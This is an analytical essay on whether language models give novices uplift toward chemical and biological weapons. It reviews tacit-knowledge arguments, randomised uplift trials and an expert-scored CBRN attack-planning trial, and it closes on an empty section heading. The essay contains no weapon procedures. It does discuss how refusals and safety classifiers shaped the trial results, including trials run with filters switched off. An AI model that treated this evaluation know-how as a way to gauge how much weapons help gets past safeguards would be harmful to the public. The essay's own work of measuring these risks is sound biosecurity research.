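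### Do model errors protect us?

Language models sometimes produce confident-sounding falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Stewart wrote in 2024 that it would be "foolhardy" to rely on a model for any critical task, and counted this unreliability among the built-in protections against misuse. The protection is greatest against novices. Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people without a grounding in the field cannot tell good guidance from bad, so the people who most need a model's help are also the least able to use it safely.

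This argument is good when the model is unreliable, but it weakens quickly as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs correct advice on twenty points and that one uncaught error ruins it. If the model is right 95% of the time and the user catches no errors, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A more knowledgeable user who catches half the errors has a 60% chance. If the model is right 99% of the time, even a user who catches no errors has an 82% chance, so in this example the better model helps more than the expertise. The example understates the user's chances because real errors are often recoverable, but errors probably also cluster on the obscure points where a novice most needs help.

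Developers have good reason to remove errors, because ordinary users want correct answers. Sandbrink expected in 2023 that hallucinations would probably disappear. Until they do, errors can also cause harm. Alampara and colleagues worry about models that invent reactions or give false safety procedures, and about a well-meaning chemistry student who doesn't recognise a dangerous answer. A mistake that stops an attack from working could still injure people nearby.

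### Can practical skill be put into words?

Most of these arguments are ultimately about tacit knowledge. Everyone in the dispute accepts that difficult laboratory work requires more than a written protocol, but they disagree about what else it requires and whether a model can supply it.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that AI developers' safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security. Their paper, published by the research organisation RAND, divides technical success into elements and contends that language models can describe these in words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay on the paper, notes that under the paper's definitions, tacit knowledge is no longer tacit once someone has expressed it.

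Brent and McKelvey's main case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. He had no real scientific training. He taught himself from the internet, carried out difficult chemical work alone, and took the project from idea to attack. According to the essay *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his notes show that following written instructions was not enough. He had to choose between alternatives, work around practical constraints and repeatedly deal with unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations required for research on animal viruses.

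Breivik's case is good evidence that a determined person can manage without a teacher. It is weaker evidence that written information alone was enough, because he also practised and may have acquired the hands-on skill by trial and error. His is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up seldom leave a record. Breivik had no AI. If the internet of 2011 was enough for someone that persistent, a chatbot would have saved him time, but it would make more difference to less patient people.

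Breivik's case is more relevant to chemical risk than to the biological risk it is meant to illustrate. He made an explosive, which is chemical work, though a different task from making a toxic agent. Biologists can reasonably doubt that we can learn much about living organisms from it.

Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding task in virology, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The dialogues support a narrower claim, that the models could state what an expert would want a user to know. They don't establish whether a novice could act on that information.

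A test that OpenAI uses has a similar limit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of unpublished multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Some of the answers are known only to people in the field, and others only to people who have tried the procedure. None of the models matched the experts' consensus score of 80%, but all of them beat 63%, the score at the 80th percentile of individual experts with PhDs. This impressive result supports Brent and McKelvey on the knowledge the test covers. But a multiple-choice test can only measure knowledge that someone has managed to put into words.

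Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of weapons programmes at George Mason University, accepts that scientists can explain some of their tacit knowledge when they work side by side, but she thinks the knowledge they cannot explain is most of the problem. Individuals have habits they are unaware of, teams know things that no single member fully knows, and organisations have ways of working that shape results. In her main example, a Soviet institute designed a biological weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon until the designers came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the site took three further years. Water, equipment and supplies differ between sites, so even a perfect protocol needs changes that its writers could not foresee.

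Olvera makes the same case about individuals in *Tacit Knowledge*, stressing the muscle memory and sense memory that people learn from a mentor in the lab.

The Soviet example is strong evidence about industrial production of a living agent. It is weaker evidence about an individual who wants a small amount of something simpler and does not need to meet a set specification. It also predates AI models that can adapt their advice to local conditions as the user reports them. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* expresses doubt that printed instructions from a model would be enough to make a usable weapon, but leaves open whether more interactive teaching would be.

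Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as the feel of handling an instrument, and an AI assistant would hardly affect it. Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people could write down but usually don't, and an assistant could help a lot with these. Communal knowledge combines expertise from several fields, and Sandbrink thinks a model that draws on many disciplines could supply some of it. Ouagrham-Gormley uses the same term for what a particular team builds up by working together, which tends to be lost when the team breaks up. A model trained on text could plausibly provide Sandbrink's kind but has little chance of providing Ouagrham-Gormley's. Both can therefore be right about communal knowledge, and the added risk depends partly on which kind an attacker needs.

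Weak tacit knowledge probably accounts for more of the difficulty in a chemical attack by one person or a small group than in a state biological programme, because no large team has to preserve its shared knowledge and chemicals do not mutate. The attackers would still need somatic tacit knowledge and would still face the problems of scale that Aum had at its plant. Models are therefore more likely to help a patient, moderately capable person get past mistakes that would have ended the project than to turn a complete beginner into a chemist.

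If hands-on skill is still the limit, novices in a laboratory should fail about as often with a good model as with a search engine. If Brent and McKelvey are right, those with the model should succeed more often, especially when something goes wrong and they have to work out why. A short trial would favor their critics, because it gives people little time to learn by practice, as Breivik did.

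## What have controlled trials in biology found?

The best evidence on uplift comes from biology, where researchers have compared novices working with and without AI in a real laboratory. Their method resembles a drug trial, with access to a model as the treatment.

### How an uplift trial works

In a well-run trial, researchers assign participants to groups at random. If participants could choose, the most motivated might pick the model, and researchers would mistake the effect of the participants' effort for an effect of the model. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including ones nobody thought to measure. It works less well in small groups, where one talented person can change the result.

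The comparison group should have web access but no language model. Without such a group, a trial may show that novices can complete a task with a model, but not that they needed the model. Keeping the group free of AI has become harder because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so researchers have to block or avoid those answers.

The people who judge the results should not know which group produced them. This matters most when they mark written plans, since a marker who expects AI to help may score its users generously. Researchers can't hide the group assignment from participants, who know whether they have a chatbot. Careful researchers also register their main measure of success in advance, so they can't run many comparisons and report whichever looks best.

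A small trial can miss a real effect, so a result that is not statistically significant does not show that the model makes no difference. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of novices succeed with the web and 20% with a model. With ten people in each group, we would expect one success against two, and chance alone often produces a gap like that. The researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, which by convention means a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

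### The first trials

The 2023 exercise at MIT, by Emily Soice and colleagues, had no comparison group that used only the web. RAND published a study with such a group in 2024. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well, and experts rated how workable the plans were. The ratings did not differ significantly between teams with and without a model (p = 0.64).

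The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* includes RAND's study among those that found limited evidence of uplift beyond internet access. That description is accurate, but a study of fifteen teams could have detected only a very large effect. The teams also used public models with their safeguards on, and refusals hindered them, so the study tested the safeguards along with the models.

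OpenAI's trial of the same year had 100 participants, half biologists with PhDs and half students with some training. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the trial showed at most a mild uplift. The experts' larger gain could be due to chance, but it may also be that people who know a field can get more out of a model.

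The results had changed by 2025, when novices who planned with Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's trial scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the company's uplift trials contributed to its decision to give the model a stricter safety designation. They also point out that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, some with eight or ten participants. The ratio also doesn't measure how good the plans were. In an earlier Anthropic trial, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

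### Tasks on a computer

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test, giving 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer ("in silico"). The tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting experiments to programming exercises, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025 and check one against another. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4.

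After statistical adjustment, novices with only the web were right about 5% of the time, and those with models over 17% of the time. The paper describes the second group as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer in each group. The second group's share of right answers was about 3.4 times the first group's. The interval is wide, but even its lower end would be a substantial gain, taking a novice from 5% to about 12%.

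The novices with models also beat human experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, they scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices with only the web. But the comparison favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, while the novices had at least an hour and a half.

On most tests, the best model alone did better than novices using models. On one test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. The novices evidently missed some of what the models could offer because they asked poor questions or didn't trust good answers. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use AI, even if the models stopped improving.

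Models gave no advantage on one long task, where the web-only group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants only had to interpret it. If so, much of the models' value on other tasks may have come from finding the right source, as the information-access threat model would predict. But this is only one task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions.

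Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%. The models improved their judgement, but a person planning real laboratory work has to act on many answers. If errors were independent, even two such answers from a participant with a model would both be right only about 20% of the time.

An important weakness in the study's design is that Zhang and colleagues randomised only part of their sample. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this study and the laboratory trial described below, nevertheless calls both randomised controlled trials. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds, most of whom did a single programming task. The other ten alternated between working with and without models. Alternation has the advantage that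 people are compared with themselves, but what they learn in one condition can carry over to the other. These ten people also supplied all the answers on six of the eight task sets, so the headline result depends heavily on a few individuals.

### Work at the bench

Laboratory trials are rarer, and the first ones were tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work attempted a standard molecular biology exercise. Those with an AI model seemed to do somewhat better than those with only the internet, but ten people are too few to establish that.

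*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. In summer 2025, the research group Active Site brought 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web and leading AI models, and 76 to use the web alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

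The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid accurately to growing cells and more advanced molecular biology. Together, they served as a proxy for a longer virology project. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Hong and colleagues took unusual care to avoid bias. They registered the main outcome before the trial began and blocked AI tools on the web-only group's devices and network. Two couriers who played no part in the analysis collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them. Instruments took most of the measurements, which left little room for subjective judgment. In an exit survey, four people in the web-only group said they had occasionally used AI, but excluding them did not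 change the conclusions.

The main outcome was completing all three of the core tasks. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which ask only whether the models helped.

| Measure | Web and models | Web only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
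| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The models did not improve the main result, but the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show much about whether the models help or hurt. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling.

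The trial had few successes because the work was much harder than the researchers or forecasters expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the web and 40.4% with models. Biologists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) had forecast 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have had a 73% chance if models had tripled the odds. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

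The result in the last row of the table is statistically significant, but it excludes everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and it is one of several comparisons. Alone it would be weak evidence, but the group with models also did better on other measures. They succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. The researchers also broke the later tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Those 21 results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because people who get ahead at one step tend to stay ahead at the next, so the results are not independent.

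In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of some improvement. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend that fell short of significance on the most demanding measure. That description seems right, and the models probably helped a little.

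Over the eight weeks, participants who had models came to find them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. For a beginner learning to handle cells without contaminating them, watching someone do it may be better than reading a good description.

### Why the two results can both be right

Zhang and colleagues found a large gain, while Hong and colleagues found a small and uncertain one, with models of about the same generation. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, since the 3.4-fold improvement Zhang and colleagues found is above the upper end of both intervals from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. But the two studies measured different things.

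A right answer completed the task in the computer-based study, but participants in the laboratory also had to carry out the procedure, notice when something looked wrong, and repeat it until it worked. The main laboratory outcome also required success at three tasks in a row, so if a participant failed any one of them, the outcome did not reflect any help the model gave with the other two.

The length of the studies may also matter. The web-only participants in the laboratory had eight weeks to learn from videos and their own mistakes, whereas those working on a computer had hours. If models mainly speed up learning, the gain should be smaller in a long study because people without a model have time to catch up. The cell-growing task fits this pattern, as the model users succeeded sooner but most of the web-only group also succeeded. The longer study is therefore a better guide to how much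 a model would help an attacker who has months to spare.

Some of the failures in the laboratory came from gaps in knowledge that the models had not filled, not only from a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their reanalysis, by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, focused on one core task in which participants first had to choose the right components and method. This choice needed no manual skill, so a good model should have been able to help.

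The original analysis may have overstated the role of laboratory skill, which looked like the main obstacle in this task. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials and 12 finished the task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which implied a 21% success rate at the practical stage. But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using both the right components and the right method. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%.

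This weakens the case that a lack of practical skill held the novices back. But the 41% success rate is probably too optimistic for the rest of the group, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or better at lab work. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. So even at that rate, perfect advice at this stage would have roughly doubled the number who completed this task, and more than half would still have failed.

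Some practical skills were also easier to pick up than many people thought. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the web-only group managed it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports them on cell growing but not on the whole sequence, since about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks even with a laboratory and materials provided.

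### Newer models

These results apply to models from 2025. One of the laboratory trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and its results appeared six months after the last session. The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, to check whether quicker tests are still reliable. That would leave months between trials, which is tolerable when a company can tighten a model's safeguards later, but less so for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall.

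There is some reason to expect more uplift in a repeat. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. Both improvements would help novices in particular, but we can't tell from them how many more people would finish the practical work.

Few trials of newer models have appeared. Gupta and colleagues compared a pre-release model with the web in a planning trial with 527 usable teams across the four CBRN fields. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight model developer Reflection, describes a much smaller trial, in which twenty people without scientific backgrounds had five hours to write a laboratory plan. Ten used Reflection's new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model.

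Seventeen of the twenty participants scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift in biology. The trial can't fully support this because it had no web-only group. The low scores do limit how large the average uplift could have been, since a web-only group could not have scored below zero. But the average may be the wrong measure, because a security agency would worry most about a novice who can get a long way in an afternoon, even if only one in ten can.

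Beam and Kimi K3 had both done very well on written tests. On one set of questions about laboratory work with pathogens, they scored 61% and 60%, when 31% was enough to beat the median expert. Yet most novices who used them could not produce a plan that earned any marks. High test scores therefore don't necessarily mean uplift, even for planning on paper. Refusals may partly explain the novices' poor results, because models answer test questions more readily than requests for help with a weapon, and Reflection trained Beam to refuse many such requests.

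### Safeguards and unskilled users

A trial with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get from the product, while a trial with them off comes closer to measuring what someone could get from a stolen model or an open-weight model they had altered. RAND's teams had safeguards on, but Hong and colleagues had the developers switch off their safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues' modest laboratory result is therefore more reassuring than it would have been with the filters running.

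The difference between the two set-ups has grown since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one underlying model released in two forms. The form for general use has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology, so a trial of one form would provide little evidence about the other.

It is less clear how well the safeguards of 2025 worked. Zhang and colleagues left them on and report that, in their written comments, 89.6% of participants with models mentioned no difficulty getting past them. The researchers take this as a sign that the safeguards hardly hindered anyone, but some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it. Many of the questions also concerned ordinary laboratory troubleshooting, which a safeguard might rightly let through.

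Critics can also argue that the participants used AI poorly. In the laboratory trial, those with models had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify what went wrong. A determined attacker might practise for much longer and could use tools that other people build around the models.

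However, Hong and colleagues found that heavier users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence, because people who are struggling ask for more help, which could hide a real benefit. The computer-based study provides stronger evidence, because models working alone outscored the novices using them. The trials therefore probably underestimate what a more skilled user could get from the models, at least on written tasks.

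### People with training

Most of these trials recruited novices, partly because novices are so numerous. But people with a biology degree are already closer to being able to cause harm, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even basic university training may help people ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Most of the few results on paper tasks show that models helped. Anthropic found that experts with Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well on a protocol-writing task as experts with only the internet. In its 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 biologists with PhD-level training, those with the model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37. This difference was statistically significant, though even the best plans were not fully workable. In a small study by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, people with graduate training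 assessed an unfamiliar biological threat. Those with models did slightly worse, partly because false answers misled them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These gains for experts are smaller in relative terms than the 3.4-fold gain for novices on computer tasks, but they could matter more. Helping an expert turn a nearly workable plan into a workable one may add more risk than helping a novice improve a hopeless plan to a poor one. A ratio of average scores cannot distinguish between these changes, so trials of experts need a clear standard for what counts as a workable plan.

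Neither of the laboratory trials included trained biologists. METR's author considers studies with such experts essential but much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and research that could be misused needs closer supervision.

Even a large effect in a laboratory would not mean an equal rise in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a companion study to the laboratory trial, forecasters considered a future repeat in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, an estimate based on judgement rather than measurement.

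## What have tests on chemistry found?

There is far less evidence on chemistry than on biology. Gupta and colleagues compare eleven studies of CBRN uplift from 2023 to 2026, including their own. Nine were wholly or mainly about biology, including all three laboratory studies. The only earlier study to cover chemistry was a 2024 Anthropic trial of 30 experts from a mix of CBRN fields, which found no significant uplift from Claude 3. Most claims about chemical uplift therefore assume that results from biology also apply to chemistry.

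### Does the biology evidence carry over?

The same uplift from an AI model adds less expected harm in chemistry than in biology, because the harm from a chemical attack grows only with the quantity delivered, whereas some pathogens spread on their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 2% in each field. A successful chemical attack harms 100 people. A successful biological attack also harms 100, but one in a hundred starts an outbreak that harms a million more. The model then adds one expected casualty per chemical attempt and 101 per biological attempt. This comparison does not show whether models provide any uplift, and the lower expected harm in chemistry does not protect against small attacks.

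Controls on materials also matter more because chemical attacks require larger quantities. A bigger attack means buying more chemicals, which makes a supplier more likely to notice. Better knowledge should therefore raise the chance of a large attack with a military agent by less than the biology trials might suggest. Common industrial chemicals are easier to get, but using them usually takes less expertise, so a model can add less there too.

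Equipment is a similar obstacle to large attacks. Aum needed a plant to make its agent in bulk, and advice alone would not have provided one. But chemical work is dangerous to the person doing it, which may make good advice more valuable and bad advice more harmful. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory could repeat a failed task as often as they liked, while someone working with a toxic chemical risks injury at every attempt and so has less chance to learn by practice.

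It is harder to tell whether the difference in skill makes AI more or less helpful in chemistry than in biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* starts from the premise that untrained people in biology more often lack skill than knowledge. Danzig's view that chemists can follow recipes suggests that knowledge is a larger part of the difficulty in chemistry, and that a model could help more there. But recipes are also the easiest thing to find with a search engine, so a model may provide little uplift even in a field where written instructions work very well. Danzig was also talking about people with the right training, which novices lack.

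The historical record gives some support to the idea that chemical attacks leave less room for improvement than biological ones, at least for crude attacks. In the database that Gupta and colleagues used, 55% of chemical plots led to the use of an agent, compared with 26% of biological plots. Even perfect advice could therefore multiply the chemical rate by at most 1.8 and the biological rate by at most 3.9. There is much more room for an increase in mass-casualty chemical attacks, since only 3% of chemical plots caused a hundred or more casualties.

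Some of these differences suggest that the biology trials overstate what a model adds in chemistry, and others suggest that they understate it. Nobody has measured how large the differences are, so chemistry needs its own trials.

### A planning trial that included chemistry

The most informative test so far is the planning trial by Gupta and colleagues, who work or worked at Amazon or at Nemesys Insights, a firm that assesses CBRN risks for the company. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable plans across the four CBRN fields. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 531, a discrepancy too small to affect the results.)

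The chemistry part had three groups:

- 45 people planned with a search engine on the first day, then revised their plans with the model on a second day.
- 47 people planned with a search engine and did not return.
- 45 people planned with the model from the start and did not return.

The first session lasted six hours and the second four. The researchers gave everyone the same goal and fixed the chemical and the target in advance, so the trial did not test whether a model helps people choose them. Participants planned the remaining stages, from acquiring materials to delivery. Across all four fields, they had 6,829 conversations with the model, or about 19 for each plan made with its help.

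At least two technical experts and two experts in terrorist or criminal operations scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. The technical experts rated each stage's accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The operational experts estimated how likely the police were to stop the plot at each stage and how likely the attacker was to carry out the non-scientific parts. If two experts disagreed widely, another expert also scored the plan.

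Gupta and colleagues set a demanding rule for what they call material uplift. On at least one measure, the model had to raise scores by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people improving an existing one. They also made the significance test stricter to account for the number of measures, because some would otherwise pass by chance.

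Amazon's model did not cross the threshold in chemistry. It produced no uplift on the technical measures, but the operational scores of improved plans came close to the threshold. The model crossed the threshold only in the radiological field, and Amazon then changed the model's training and filters until it no longer did.

The researchers also ran secondary tests in which the experts looked only at plans made with the model. The table gives the main results, with the historical benchmarks in brackets.

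| Field | Material uplift | Rated expert-level in instruction | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

With the same model and the same design, experts judged the instruction to be expert-level more than three times as often in chemistry as in biology (third column). This is a good reason not to substitute results from one field for results from the other. However, different experts judged each field, and the chemists may have been more generous.

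"Expert-level" here means comparable to teaching by someone with a PhD who is experienced at explaining technical subjects to non-experts. 69% of the chemical plans met this standard, yet the technical scores showed no uplift. Perhaps the web already offers instruction good enough for a plan on paper, or perhaps participants failed to use the model's answers in their plans. Zhang and colleagues saw something like the second possibility in biology, where models working alone often outscored the novices using them. The experts did not rate the instruction available to the web-only groups, so the 69% figure cannot show which explanation is right.

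Another secondary test provides very little information. In it, 97.8% of the chemical plans involved at least one conversation counted as giving scientific or technical instruction. But a conversation counted if a single response contained one instructional word and one technical word from prepared lists, and almost any useful conversation about chemistry would meet that standard.

### How much does the negative result rule out?

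The model may have had an effect even though the results did not meet the rule for material uplift. The test of writing a plan from scratch compared 45 people who had the model with 92 who did not. With groups of that size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is fairly large. If the researchers corrected for testing many measures, the difference would have to be larger for the same chance of detection. For thirty tests, it would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations.

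Requiring success in both comparisons makes the rule even stricter. If a model did provide enough uplift to pass, and each comparison independently had an 80% chance of detecting it, the model would pass both only 64% of the time. A model that greatly improved existing plans but was no better than the web for writing new ones would not pass, even though someone who already has a plan might be more dangerous than someone starting from nothing.

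The minimum size of the gain is a more serious problem. A tenth of the scale is a sensible minimum for a score out of ten, but for a probability it means ten percentage points. If a model raised the chance that an attempt would cause mass casualties from 2% to 11%, that chance would be more than five times as high, but the increase would be too small to count. The rule could therefore miss the kind of increase that matters most here, a large relative increase in the probability of an unlikely outcome.

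The instructions to the experts may also have hidden some of the model's help. Gupta and colleagues told them not to penalise a brief plan if they were fairly sure its author could have filled in the details with more time. This was reasonable, since a real attacker might have months. But filling in details is one of the things a language model does best, and the instruction gave the web-only groups some credit for details they hadn't written.

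In another respect, the rule made uplift easier to find, since a pass on any one of many measures was enough, yet chemistry passed none. The blind scoring, web-only comparison and large number of participants also make this much better evidence than a developer's own impression of its model. The result is good evidence against a very large, general improvement in novices' plans, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

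The operational result deserves more attention than Gupta and colleagues give it. They argue that technical uplift matters more for chemical and biological risk, and operational uplift more for nuclear smuggling. They give low-to-medium priority to finding out why the model improved the operational scores. But attackers who want a controlled chemical have to get materials without alarming a supplier, and chemical plots can fail because the police find out. Help with the non-scientific parts of a plan could therefore matter a good deal in chemistry.

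The operational experts put the average chance of delivery at 17% for chemical plans written with the model in one day and at 28% for plans that people first wrote without it and then improved with it. Much of that gap could be due to the extra day of work rather than the model.

### Reading the likelihood estimates

The study's experts gave plans made with the model an 11% chance of delivery, against a historical benchmark of 55%, and an 11% chance of mass casualties, against a historical benchmark of 3%. These comparisons don't measure uplift, because web-only plans might have scored just as high. The experts also estimated both likelihoods for web-only plans, and those estimates went into the test for material uplift, which chemistry did not pass.

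The historical benchmarks are also based on a different task. The plots in the database include crude attacks by people who used whatever they could manage. Participants in the trial had to plan an attack meant to cause at least a hundred casualties, with a chemical they had not chosen. We would expect them to deliver a weapon less often than the historical plotters, and to cause mass casualties more often when they did. Participants using the model could therefore fall below one benchmark and above the other even if the model had no effect.

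Each 11% figure is the lower of two averages, one from each group of experts. The full estimates for chemistry show how far the groups differed.

| Plans made with the model | Delivery, technical experts | Mass casualties, technical experts | Delivery, operational experts | Mass casualties, operational experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 12% | 12% | 17% | 16% |
| Improved on a second day | 11% | 11% | 28% | 23% |

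The technical experts gave the same figures for delivery and for mass casualties, which implies that nearly every delivery would cause at least a hundred casualties. Historically, only about 5% of chemical releases have caused that many. If that rate applied to these plans, an 11% chance of delivery would give about a 0.6% chance of mass casualties, well below the 3% benchmark.

It is reasonable to expect a higher rate in the trial than in the historical record, because all the plans aimed at mass casualties and the experts were estimating the chance of delivery "in the way intended", which excludes the botched releases in that record. But a rate of almost 100% is hard to believe. The chemistry experts may have treated delivery and mass casualties as one question. The technical experts in biology gave them different estimates, 7% for delivery and 2.6% for mass casualties.

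The estimates could also be too high because each group of experts judged the whole plan from its own specialism. The technical experts may have mostly considered whether the science would work, and the operational experts whether the attacker would avoid being caught. If so, and if the two were independent, the chance of delivery would be nearer 11% times 23%, or about 2.5%, because an attack needs both. The chance of mass casualties would be about 2%.

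Experts can also misjudge how novices will fare in practice, as forecasters did before Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Gupta and colleagues stress that nobody carried out any of the plans in their trial, and nobody should. The estimates are informed guesses about work that people with at least one chemistry course had only described.

An average also does not show how the risk varies between plans. A mean of 11% could come from ninety plans that each had about an 11% chance of success, or from ten very good plans and eighty hopeless ones. The two cases would need different responses, and the second would be more worrying if the good plans mostly came from people who had used the model well.

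### Whom and what did the trial test?

Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no scientific training, reasoning that they could not act on a model's guidance. They also excluded anyone with a chemistry degree, arguing that such people can already plan or carry out an attack, so a model would not newly enable them. This second argument seems too strong. Most chemists have never worked on anything like a weapon, and Aum's trained chemists ran into problems they could not solve. A trial of novices provides little evidence about whether a model would help a chemist working outside their specialism.

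The paper describes the model only as a pre-release frontier model, but it could plausibly be Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, report that Nemesys Insights ran an uplift study of that model with nearly 800 participants. That study also found meaningful uplift only in the radiological field and put chemistry below the threshold. The number of participants differs, but 800 could be the total before the researchers removed unusable plans. If this was the same study, the two papers count as one piece of evidence about chemistry.

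Nova 2.0 Lite was not among the strongest models of 2026. It scored 29% on a difficult test of troubleshooting in virology, while Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 on an updated version of the same test. A negative result for Nova 2.0 Lite would therefore be weak evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1.

The results also depend on whether the model was refusing requests. Gupta and colleagues give no refusal rate. Krishna and colleagues say the chemistry results confirm that Amazon's existing safety systems are effective, which suggests that at least some safeguards were on. If so, someone using an equally capable model without safeguards might get more help than the participants did.

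### What do knowledge tests add?

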